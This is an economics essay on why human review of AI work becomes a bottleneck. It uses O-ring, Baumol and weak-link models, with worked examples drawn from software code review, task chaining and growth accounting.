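# Human judgment as the bottleneck in AI production: O-ring and Baumol effects on the value of oversight

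## Why a human step can gain value when the rest is automated

AI systems can draft software, contracts and reports in minutes, but in many firms a person still has to check the draft and decide whether to use it. Two economic ideas older than modern AI, the O-ring theory of production and Baumol's cost disease, suggest that a step like this tends to become more valuable when the steps around it are automated. It is less clear whether the people who do the checking end up better paid, or whether firms find ways to do without them.

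Suppose three developers at a software company each write one code change per eight-hour day. They submit each change as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it goes into the product. A reviewer spends an hour reading each one, asking for corrections if needed, and approving it. The reviewer has six hours a day for this work, so the team releases three changes a day and the reviewer has three hours to spare. Then an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) takes over the writing and can produce thirty changes a day. The reviewer still needs an hour for each, so the team releases six a day, and would still release six if the agent were twice as fast.

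In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) points out that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. That is no longer true, because agents sped up the writing but not the human reading. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that the time from submission to approval rose 56% after firms adopted coding agents, as Woodruff (2026) recounts in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

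### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other. In the example, drafts and review hours are complements. A seventh hour of review would have added nothing when the team had three drafts a day, but with thirty drafts a day it lets the team release one more change. With substitutes, more of one lowers the value of an extra unit of the other. The agent and the three developers are substitutes, since a team with thirty drafts from the agent has little use for a thirty-first from a person.

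A bottleneck is the step whose limited supply or quality holds back total output. The agent moved the bottleneck from writing to review, although review has not changed. Economists also use the term "weak link", from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Charles Jones uses this idea in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

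The example is extreme, because no number of drafts can replace an hour of review. In real work, some substitution is possible. An agent can attach tests and a clear summary, which help the reviewer get through the change faster. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, no amount of one input makes up for a lack of the other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated σ at 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They found that successive AI tools raised the number of commits (small recorded changes to code) by 180% in total, but releases of finished software by only 30%. They caution that software is far ahead of other fields in its use of AI, so the estimate may not apply to them.

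Autor (2015) argues in *Why are there still so many jobs?* that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it." Autor's condition is that each input must be essential, so that improving one does not remove the need for another. If a firm can leave out the human step, the argument no longer applies to that step.

### O-rings and string quartets

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after these seals and models production in which many tasks must all go right. Kremer defines a worker's skill as the share of a product's full value that the worker preserves, on average, when doing a task. These shares multiply, so one bad step ruins good work everywhere else. A firm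 also cannot replace one excellent worker with several mediocre ones, just as a restaurant cannot match one good chef's cooking by hiring two mediocre chefs. A firm whose other workers are excellent therefore gains the most from an excellent worker in the remaining job, and will bid the most for one. Where tasks come in sequence, the best workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there wastes more finished work. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before the master did the face and hands. A reviewer who approves finished code similarly works at a late stage, when most of the work has already been done.

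Kremer built his model to explain differences in income between countries, and all the workers in it are human. Gans and Goldfarb extended the idea to machines in *O-Ring Automation*. Their model includes a focus effect, in which a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker uses the freed time to do the remaining tasks better.

William Baumol developed the idea behind the Baumol effect with William Bowen in a study of the performing arts. They observed, in a passage quoted in the blog post *baumols cost disease and healthcare* (2013), that a violinist playing Schubert in a concert hall produces about as much per hour as ever. The violinist's pay has still risen because, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains, a quartet has to raise wages to keep players who could earn more elsewhere. The economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, quoted in the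 Slate Star Codex post *Book Review*, give figures for a Beethoven quartet. One performance takes 2.66 hours of labour, which at the average production worker's wage cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, after adjusting for inflation.

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) describes an economy with two sectors, one in which output per hour keeps growing and one in which it does not. The cost of the slow sector's output rises without limit relative to the other's, which is known as the Baumol effect. Code review fits the slow sector as long as reading a draft takes as much time as before while the price of producing one drops to a few dollars. But Baumol also argued that when customers can do without a service, they buy less of it as its relative cost rises, and it may vanish. His example was the large, stately house, which had become too expensive to run even for the wealthy.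 Higher education survived because families kept paying for it. Human review could go either way, depending on whether firms and their customers think they can do without it.

### Cost share, shadow price and wage

People who say that human judgment is becoming "more valuable" may mean that review's share of total cost is rising, that its shadow price is rising, or that the firm is paying overseers a higher wage. The shadow price is how much one more hour of review would add to the value of output, whether or not anyone receives that amount.

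Suppose everyone's time on the software team costs $100 an hour, a draft from the agent costs $10, and a released change is worth $1,000 to the firm.

| Per day | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the team can draft | 3 | 30 |
| Changes released | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of drafting the released changes | $2,400 | $60 |
| Cost of reviewing them | $300 | $600 |
| Review's share of the cost | 11% | 91% |
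| Value of one more hour of review | $0 | $990 |
| Reviewer's hourly wage | $100 | $100 |

Review's share of the cost rises from a ninth to nearly all of it, mostly because drafting has become so cheap. An extra hour of review was worth nothing while the reviewer had hours to spare, but now it allows the release of another change worth $1,000, whose draft costs only $10. The wage does not change. This is consistent with Baumol's model, in which the relative cost of work whose productivity grows slowly depends only on the productivity of the two sectors, and rises whether or not wages do.

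The firm pays the reviewer what it must to keep them. If the three developers whom the agent displaced can also review code, reviewers are easier to find. The firm moves all three into review and releases 24 changes a day. With a fifth reviewer it clears all 30 drafts, and another hour of review is again worth nothing. The wage rises if capable reviewers are scarce across the whole market and other employers bid for them.

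A reviewer's skill may also be tied to one firm. In Woodruff's account of the Chen and Stratton study, people already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews, compared with the 17% expected if reviewers had been picked at random. That familiarity is worth a lot to the company that owns the code but little to anyone else, so outside offers probably won't raise the reviewer's pay anywhere near the shadow price. Baumol's musicians, by contrast, earned more because other employers paid more, even though quartet players had not become a bottleneck.

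The prices in the table are invented. They show that the three quantities can differ, but not how much they differ in real firms.

### Deference and overseers

An AI system shows deference when it waits for and obeys a human decision before or while it acts. The agent in the example does this when it submits its change and then waits. An overseer is a person who checks, approves, corrects or stops the work of AI systems, such as the code reviewer, a lawyer who signs off an AI-drafted contract, or an operator who can halt an agent halfway through a task.

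When an AI agent defers to a human reviewer, its finished work sits in a queue until the reviewer gets to it. How much the firm gains from this depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the delay is the same but no errors are caught.

Overseers work at the start of the process as well as the end. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of the agent per instruction. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this division of work a "sandwich", with human intent at the front, machine execution in the middle and human verification at the end. They expect verification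 to be the scarce part, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of execution while checking takes human time and experience.

### Four responses to a scarce human step

A firm with thirty drafts and six hours of reviewer time can skip human review, replace it with an AI checker, ration it, invest in it, or combine these options.

Bypassing the check means releasing AI work without it. Some people openly defend this for at least part of the work. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Bypass can also happen gradually while the approval step formally stays in place. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company that set out to double the number of merged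 changes per engineer. The load on each reviewer doubled, and a larger share of human approvals came without comment. This is at most a hint of bypass, because an approval without comment may just mean that the change was good, and the rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat.

Replacing the reviewer with another AI system lowers the verification cost, meaning what it costs to establish that a piece of AI work is acceptable. Anthropic's review tool averages $15–25 per change, against $100 for the reviewer's hour in the example. The practice seems to be common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The main worry is correlated errors, which the AI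 checker misses because it shares them with the AI worker. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can therefore create false confidence.

Rationing means keeping the human check for the work that needs it most, or reducing the amount of work that arrives. Osmani has agents sort batches of incoming pull requests on his own projects, which changes what he spends his time reading. Woodruff would rather developers generated half as much code and capped the size of each change.

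The remaining option is to invest in the step through training, better tools, higher pay or more people. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that firms in their data cut coding labour by 23% and raised review labour by 43%. Woodruff doubts that hiring alone can go much further when reviewers have to know the code already. AI review tools can also be part of this investment, unless their decisions are final, in which case they replace the human step. Anthropic's tool raised the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, but it cannot approve them.

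The same shadow price gives a firm a reason to do any of these things, so scarcity may not protect human oversight. When an hour of review is worth $990, training that lets the reviewer properly check one more change a day is worth $990 a day. A checker that releases one more change a day without a reviewer is worth the same, minus its running cost and the damage from errors it misses. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace and 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that a firm can shorten approval times either by helping reviewers or by having a model sign off another model's work, and that the two look identical on a manager's dashboard.

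Firms may have a stronger incentive to automate human tasks as fewer of them remain. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has nineteen other tasks, the firm still needs the worker afterwards, but if it is the last task, the firm saves the whole wage. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that better automation can raise the value of the people a firm retains. He adds that once full automation becomes credible, the firm's alternative to employing them also improves, which makes the effect on wages harder to predict. A high shadow price on human oversight therefore gives firms a reason to either pay for better overseers or automate the oversight. Their choice will depend on the losses a missed error causes and who bears them.

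## O-ring models: when the quality of every step multiplies

The software team's reviewer became more valuable because the agent wrote more drafts than one person could read. In Kremer's O-ring model, the person at the last step also becomes more valuable when the drafts get better, even if their number doesn't increase.

### Kremer's formula

For a product that takes n tasks, Kremer gives expected output as

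E(y) = K^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where each q is the quality of one task (the share of value it preserves), K is the firm's capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, and B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Now raise the quality of one task slightly and leave everything else alone. For each unit of improvement, output rises by K^α × nB times the product of all the other q's. The quality of the other steps therefore determines what an improvement in this one is worth.

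Suppose a market report sells for $1,000 if all five steps go perfectly. AI does the first four, and a person does the fifth. If the AI's quality is 0.8 at each step, its four steps together preserve 41% of the value, and raising the person's quality from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about $20 per report. If the AI's quality rises to 0.99, the same improvement adds $48. If each step instead contributed a separate $200 to the price, the improvement would be worth $10 however good the AI was.

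The improvement is worth at most $50, when the AI's work is perfect, which is only $2 more than at 0.99. So AI progress raises the value of the improvement a lot while AI goes from poor to good, but adds little after that.

Poor work in some steps also lowers the value of good work in the others. Kremer imagines halving the quality of all workers in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Production falls by 75%, and so does the gain from better work in every other task. By the same arithmetic, a firm that uses unreliable AI for two steps has less reason to pay for excellent people for the rest.

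Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. If the person tends to make mistakes on the same hard reports that the AI gets wrong, more careful human work saves fewer reports, because the AI's mistakes have already ruined those ones.

Autor argues that automation complements the tasks it cannot replace. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes this argument at length, and it also applies when other steps become cheaper or faster. Kremer's formula covers only reliability, so the model must also include a worker's hours to show what happens when machines save time.

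### Fixed hours and the focus effect

Gans and Goldfarb add them. In their model, which Imas and a co-author walk through, one worker's job consists of n tasks whose qualities multiply. The worker has h hours a day, and the quality of a task is a times the hours spent on it, where a measures how productive the worker is. All tasks are alike, so the best plan is to spend h/n hours on each. Output is then

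(ah/n)^n

The firm can rent a machine for any task at a cost of r. The machine does the task at quality θ and takes none of the worker's time. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n−k that are left, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

The second factor contains the focus effect, because the worker now spends more hours on each remaining task. Dividing the second expression by the first shows that automation raises output when the ratio of the machine's quality to the worker's former quality, ah/n, exceeds ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k).

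Take a worker with four tasks and an eight-hour day, who used to spend two hours on each.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task (before = 1) | Machine quality needed for output to rise (worker's former quality = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 63% |

With three of the four tasks automated, the worker spends all eight hours on the fourth and does it four times as well. The three machines can therefore cut the product's quality to a quarter before output falls below its old level. They reach that limit if each does its task 63% as well as the worker did, since 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.25. A firm could therefore gain from machines that are above 63% but still clearly worse than the worker was at those tasks.

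Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model. The first is that a firm can't decide whether to automate each task separately, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A machine with 45% of the worker's former quality raises output by 7% if the firm uses it for one task but lowers output by 19% if it is used for two.

The second result is that firms can adopt machines in bundles. Suppose the worker's output was worth $100 a day, a machine rents for $150, and its quality equals the worker's former quality. One machine raises output to $237, a gain of $137, which is less than the rent. Two raise it to $400, a gain of $300, which just covers the rent on both. If the machine's quality rises slightly above that level, the firm goes straight from no machines to two. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model,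 doing one task keeps workers good at related ones, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little, and automating the rest adds more.

The third result is that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the machines raise the value of the tasks that the worker still does. This result concerns what each worker produces, so we can infer little from it about how many workers the firm will want. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each go from making one calculator a day to making ten. The firm needs only one worker if customers buy no more calculators than before, but it may hire more workers if customers buy far more at the lower price.

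Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which are commonly used to forecast job losses, overstate displacement when tasks are complements. These indices measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with or take over, and they typically add the tasks up as if each were separate.

### Does more time make the human step better?

The low thresholds in the table depend on the assumption that doubling the hours always doubles the quality. That is hard to believe for judgment, because a reviewer who already catches 90% of what matters can't become four times as good.

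Suppose instead that quality can't exceed 1, as in Kremer's version, and that the worker was at 0.9 on each of the four tasks. Extra hours can lift the remaining tasks only from 0.9 to 1. For output to rise, the machine now needs 73% of the worker's former quality if it takes over one task, 90% if it takes over two and 97% if it takes over three. If extra time doesn't improve the remaining tasks, the machine has to be as good as the worker was. The focus effect is therefore strongest where the worker used to be badly rushed.

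Some evidence suggests that extra time spent on AI output can be wasted. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces results from Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks and a random group had access to ChatGPT. Average time fell from 27 minutes to 17 with ChatGPT. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, and those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting the text in. People who spent longer editing did not get better grades, and the group's average grade was no higher than the grade for raw ChatGPT output. These were short tasks with an early chatbot, and participants chose how long to edit, so those with weak drafts may have spent longer. The result doesn't rule out that an extra hour of an expert's time would improve a contract.

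Workers may also not spend the freed time as the firm would like. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and support tickets, then spends the saved hours polishing a tool they enjoy working on. Even time spent on oversight may be misdirected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, concludes that oversight catches errors only when the person looks at the right layer of the system's work, trusts the system to the right degree and has to meet a recorded standard. A reviewer who reads only the finished paper, for example, may miss a fault in the data behind it.

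### When judgment is the last manual task

Suppose the firm has automated everything except one task, such as deciding whether the work is good enough to release. The worker spends the whole day on it, at quality ah. Let p be the value of a unit of output and w the worker's daily wage. With the worker, the firm earns

p × θ^(n−1) × ah − (n−1)r − w

If it automates judgment too, it earns

p × θ^n − nr

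Removing the worker pays when

w − r > p × θ^(n−1) × (ah − θ)

The left side is the wage saved minus the rent on one more machine. The right side is the value of the output lost because the machine's judgment is worse than the person's. If switching also has a one-off cost, the saving has to cover that too. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) counts managerial know-how, restructuring and process redesign among such costs.

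On the right side, better machines raise θ^(n−1), so the person's remaining advantage applies to a more valuable product, but they also shrink that advantage. For example, suppose a job has four tasks, the person's quality on the last task is 1, all the machines have the same quality, and perfect output is worth $4,000 a day.

| Machine quality (person = 1) | Daily output with the person | Daily output with machines only | Output lost by removing the person |
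|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| 0.75 | $1,688 | $1,266 | $422 |
| 0.90 | $2,916 | $2,624 | $292 |
| 0.96 | $3,539 | $3,397 | $142 |

A 1% improvement in the person's work is worth $5 a day in the first row and $35 in the last, so the shadow price of good judgment rises down the table. The loss from removing the person rises at first, peaks when the machines are three-quarters as good, and then falls quickly. If the wage is $220 and a machine rents for $20, the firm saves $200 by removing the person. It does so when machine quality reaches about 0.94, even though improving the person's work is worth more at that point than at any lower machine quality.

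With higher pay, the firm reaches that point sooner. If the person has bargained their wage up to $320 by the time the machines reach 0.90, removing the person saves $300 and costs $292 in lost output. The human step has become more valuable, but the saving from eliminating the job has also risen and now exceeds the lost output, so the firm eliminates the job.

A reader commenting on Imas's post made the same prediction about white-collar workers: "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Autor finds a similar shift for a whole economy. While people are a bottleneck, the value of an extra hour of labour grows with total output, but once machines can do every task, that value stays at the cost of the computing the hour saves.

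The job ends abruptly only if machines improve at judgment too. If the other three machines get better while the person's replacement stays at 0.5, removing the person loses more and more output, so the job becomes safer as well as more valuable. Imas applies the idea of a last task to truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, and to management consultants, who have seven or eight. AI already helps with more of the consultant's work, but a firm that automates driving can save the whole wage, so Imas thinks the driver may be at greater risk. An overseer whose job has shrunk to a single approval step is in a similar position to the driver.

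### Chains of AI steps

So far the order of the tasks has not mattered. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) puts them in a sequence and examines where in it a person is needed. A person can do a step by hand, an AI can do it and a person can check the result, or an AI can do it and pass the result unchecked to another AI step. A run of AI steps with one check at the end is called a chain.

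For example, a data scientist might define a question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. If an AI does the middle three steps as one chain, the data scientist checks only the draft report.

Each AI step succeeds with some probability, and a chain succeeds only if every step in it does, which is the O-ring part of the model. When an attempt fails, the person sees this at the final check and has the AI try again. The expected human time for a chain is

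(time to prompt and check the last step once) ÷ (product of the success probabilities of all its steps)

Adding a step to a chain makes failure more likely but doesn't add a check. As a result, a firm may give the AI a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues work through a case with three steps, whose times can be read as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
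|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps in a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time and so needs about four attempts, but each needs only a four-minute check, for a total of 15.6 minutes. The person is now involved at one point in the process instead of three, and no longer sees the second step, even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time.

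The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but if the steps AI does better are next to each other, it chains them and checks once.

Better AI can also remove human steps suddenly. In a two-step example with AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and a person checks that work and does the hard step. Above about 0.92, the AI does both steps and the person only does a single check.

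The model is less encouraging about pay than Gans and Goldfarb's. Demirer and colleagues let long-run wages depend on the skills a job requires. A chain requires only the skill to check its last step, so the firm may end up with one overseer who is less skilled than the people the chain replaced. But checking may require different knowledge, and the model does not determine whether jobs become broader or narrower.

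Demirer and colleagues tested whether AI use clusters in this way. They needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people use it for, and the order of the steps. For the first two, they used human ratings of what AI can do and Anthropic's data on millions of conversations with Claude, both matched to tasks in O\*NET, the standard US database of what occupations involve. O\*NET lists roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations but not their order, so they used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to put the tasks in order. They also used a second dataset of 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had recorded the order. The information on AI use is weaker in this dataset, because they had to take it from the O\*NET task most similar to each step.

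The average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in 1,000 random reshuffles of the same steps. Still, an average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs in the occupations were a single step.

In the occupations studied, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did either the task just before or the one just after. Comparing only similar occupations or similar kinds of task reduced the difference to between 4 and 6 points, so some of the original 11 points probably came from AI being used more in some occupations than in others. In these narrower comparisons, AI use two positions away made no detectable difference.

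The third test was whether AI does less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter was associated with an AI share 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In the occupations, the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. A February 2026 version of the paper had reported a substantial effect in the occupations, but the October version does not report one. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where the order of the steps is properly recorded. That is plausible, but the result then rests on the narrower dataset.

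The paper describes all three findings as associations. Its tests also treat checked and unchecked AI work alike, so the data don't show whether anyone checked the work between two AI steps. There is reasonable evidence that AI steps cluster, but none yet that clustering has reduced the number of points at which a person checks the work.

### Mistakes that someone can repair

Kremer's formula suits mistakes that nobody can undo, and some mistakes of judgment are of this kind. If the data scientist picks the wrong question, a perfect analysis of it is worth little. But in many jobs, mistakes do less damage. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. If two average reviewers together find what one excellent reviewer finds, the firm has no special reason to bid for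 the excellent one.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) treat cognitive tools such as AI as substitutes for skill at carrying out work, and argue that whether they complement judgment depends on the tool. Tasks can also be linked for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), automating one of two tasks can lower or raise the cost of having people do the other.

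Better AI can raise or lower the value of code review, depending on the company's rule for releasing code. If the company releases nothing without approval, review acts as a multiplier. Without it there is no output, and better code makes each approval worth more. If the company would release the code anyway, review serves to repair it, and better code leaves less to repair. Suppose a reviewer improves from fixing 50% of faulty changes to fixing 60%. That fixes two more changes in every hundred if 20% of the AI's changes are faulty, but only one more in every five hundred if 2% are.

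In Kremer's sequential version, which puts the best workers last, workers notice defective items and stop working on them. An extra percentage point of reliability is worth 1% of the item's price at that stage, for example $2 on a half-finished item worth $200 and $10 on a finished one worth $1,000. Cheap AI weakens this argument for valuing the person at the last stage. If earlier stages cost almost nothing and competition passes the saving on to buyers, the finished item sells for less, so reliability at the last stage is worth less.

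Cheap retries further reduce the cost of mistakes, provided someone notices the mistakes. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds half the time, the firm spends an average of $20 per success. In Kremer's basic model, it would instead lose half the value of a $1,000 product. The chaining model relies on such retries and assumes that the final check catches every failure.

Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts every good result and one in ten bad ones. When the AI does only the third step in Demirer and colleagues' example, about 1% of the accepted results are bad. With the three-step chain, the share rises to 22%, because the reviewer sees about three bad results for every good one. A firm that adopts long chains of unreliable steps saves a great deal of human time, but it needs a much more accurate reviewer at the end.

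## Baumol and weak-link models: the price of human attention

The O-ring models show what good review is worth to the firm that buys it. Reviewers' pay also depends on the other jobs open to them, and Baumol's model shows how.

### How other jobs set the wage

Baumol's economy has two kinds of work, with labour as the only input. In slow work, such as reviewing, an hour always produces a units. In fast work, an hour produces b × e^(rt) units after t years, where r is the yearly rate of improvement. People can move between the two, so both pay the same hourly wage, w. A unit of slow work costs w/a and a unit of fast work costs w/(b × e^(rt)). Dividing the first cost by the second gives

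(b/a) × e^(rt)

The wage cancels out, so the relative cost of slow work rises at rate r whatever happens to pay. To make pay rise as well, Baumol assumed that wages in both kinds of work keep up with output per hour in the fast kind, because employers in fast work bid for the same people.

Suppose a new tool lets the software team's developers write two changes a day instead of one, and the price of a written change stays the same. An hour of writing code is then worth $200 to employers instead of $100. Reviewers who can also write code will leave reviewing unless their pay rises too, even though they review no faster than before.

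Suppose instead that the AI agent writes the code by itself, at $10 a draft. A developer who needs eight hours for a draft is then worth only $1.25 an hour to a firm that could use the agent, so no employer will hire reviewers away to write code. If reviewers' best job option outside software pays $60 an hour, the firm can push their pay down towards $60, and displaced developers will compete with them for the review jobs. Reviewers therefore earn less, even though review has become far more expensive relative to drafting.

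Baumol's channel therefore raises overseers' pay only if AI makes people more productive in the other jobs overseers could take. It may still raise pay for a lawyer who checks AI-drafted contracts, if AI helps lawyers win more cases in court but can't appear there itself. It raises pay much less for people whose only other skill is the work that AI took over.

The model also predicts where people will work. In an example from Coey (2025), people want houses and code in equal amounts, and only coders become more productive. At first, half the workforce builds houses. When coders are ten times as productive, 91% of workers build houses, and at a hundred times, 99% do. If every piece of AI work needed one human check, people would move into checking in the same way. Total growth in the example slows towards zero, because almost nobody works in the part that is improving. Coey points out that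 people could still be much richer, since code counts for less and less in growth statistics as its price collapses.

### When review becomes most of the cost

As AI work gets cheaper, review's share of the cost can rise well beyond the software team's 91%. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis studied the market in which firms buy access to language models and found that the price of "intelligence" had fallen roughly a thousandfold (abstract reproduced in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*).

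Suppose a task takes $100 of AI work and $100 of human review. If the price of AI work falls tenfold and the reviewer's wage stays the same, review rises from half the cost to 91%. It reaches 99% after a hundredfold fall and 99.9% after a thousandfold fall. The AI work then costs ten cents, so making it free would save the firm only ten cents more per task. Any larger saving has to come from review.

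A firm's spending on AI may fall more slowly than the price. If the firm responds to the thousandfold price drop by using ten times as much AI work per task, for example by having the agent make several attempts, review's share is 99%, which hardly changes the result.

### The weak-link function

These examples fix the amount of review that each task needs. The standard way to allow for some substitution is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With A for the amount of AI work and H for the amount of human work, its simplest form is

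Y = (A^ρ + H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes

Y = AH/(A + H)

Differentiating by H gives the shadow price of human work, A²/(A + H)². Multiplying this by H and dividing by total output gives human work's share of the value, A/(A + H). With one unit of human work, the numbers are:

| AI work (A) | Output | Shadow price of human work | Shadow price of AI work | Human share |
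|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 99% |

The first tenfold increase in AI work more than triples the shadow price of human work, and the next raises it by less than a fifth. Output can never exceed 1 because there is only one unit of human work, so the shadow price levels off just below 1 as AI work increases. The value of additional AI work falls towards zero.

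These shadow prices depend only on the ratio of AI work to human work. If AI work grows from 1 to 10 and displaced workers also raise the supply of human review from 1 to 10, the shadow price of review returns to 0.25. Both the bidding in Baumol's model and the scarcity in this one can therefore fail if AI leaves too many people without better work than review.

A lower σ makes the rise quicker and shorter. At 0.25, Demirer, Musolff and Yang's estimate for software, the shadow price in this function starts at 0.40, reaches 0.85 when AI work doubles, and is almost exactly 1 when AI work has grown tenfold. If the estimate is right and the function roughly describes a software team, most of the rise in the value of human effort comes early.

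Human work can also gain value when σ is above 1, even as its share of income falls, so a falling labour share is poor evidence that human work is losing value. At σ = 2, the same three amounts of AI work give shadow prices for human work of 2, 4.2 and 11, while the human share falls from 50% to 24% and then 9%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which adds physical capital to a model of labour and AI, finds that more AI lowers labour's share once σ exceeds 1 but lowers the wage only once σ exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more while receiving a smaller part of total income.

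### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much such weak links have slowed U.S. growth and how much they will slow it in future.

In their model, output depends on a fixed set of essential tasks. Machines or people can do each task, and firms switch a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. The people freed by the switch move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour, much as in the focus effect.

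Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1 but do not estimate it. The March 2026 version of their paper uses 0.3. They cite estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, which are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be no higher, because those estimates also include the effect of switching tasks to machines. They add that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. The value of AI work in the table above shrinks in a similar way. This is reasonable support for weak links in the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show how easily AI could replace a contract reviewer.

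To work out which tasks machines did in each decade since 1950, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that already existed in 1950 and estimate when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improve faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The tasks that people still did would have limited the gains from better machines, and at least 87% of the growth in total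 factor productivity, meaning output growth that more capital and labour can't explain, would have disappeared.

That result depends on uncertain inputs. With σ at 0.1 the lost share is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. If tasks switched to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum difference between machine and human improvement would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and they plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

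Their model also gives a simple formula for the gain from unlimited, free automation of some tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of total costs, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

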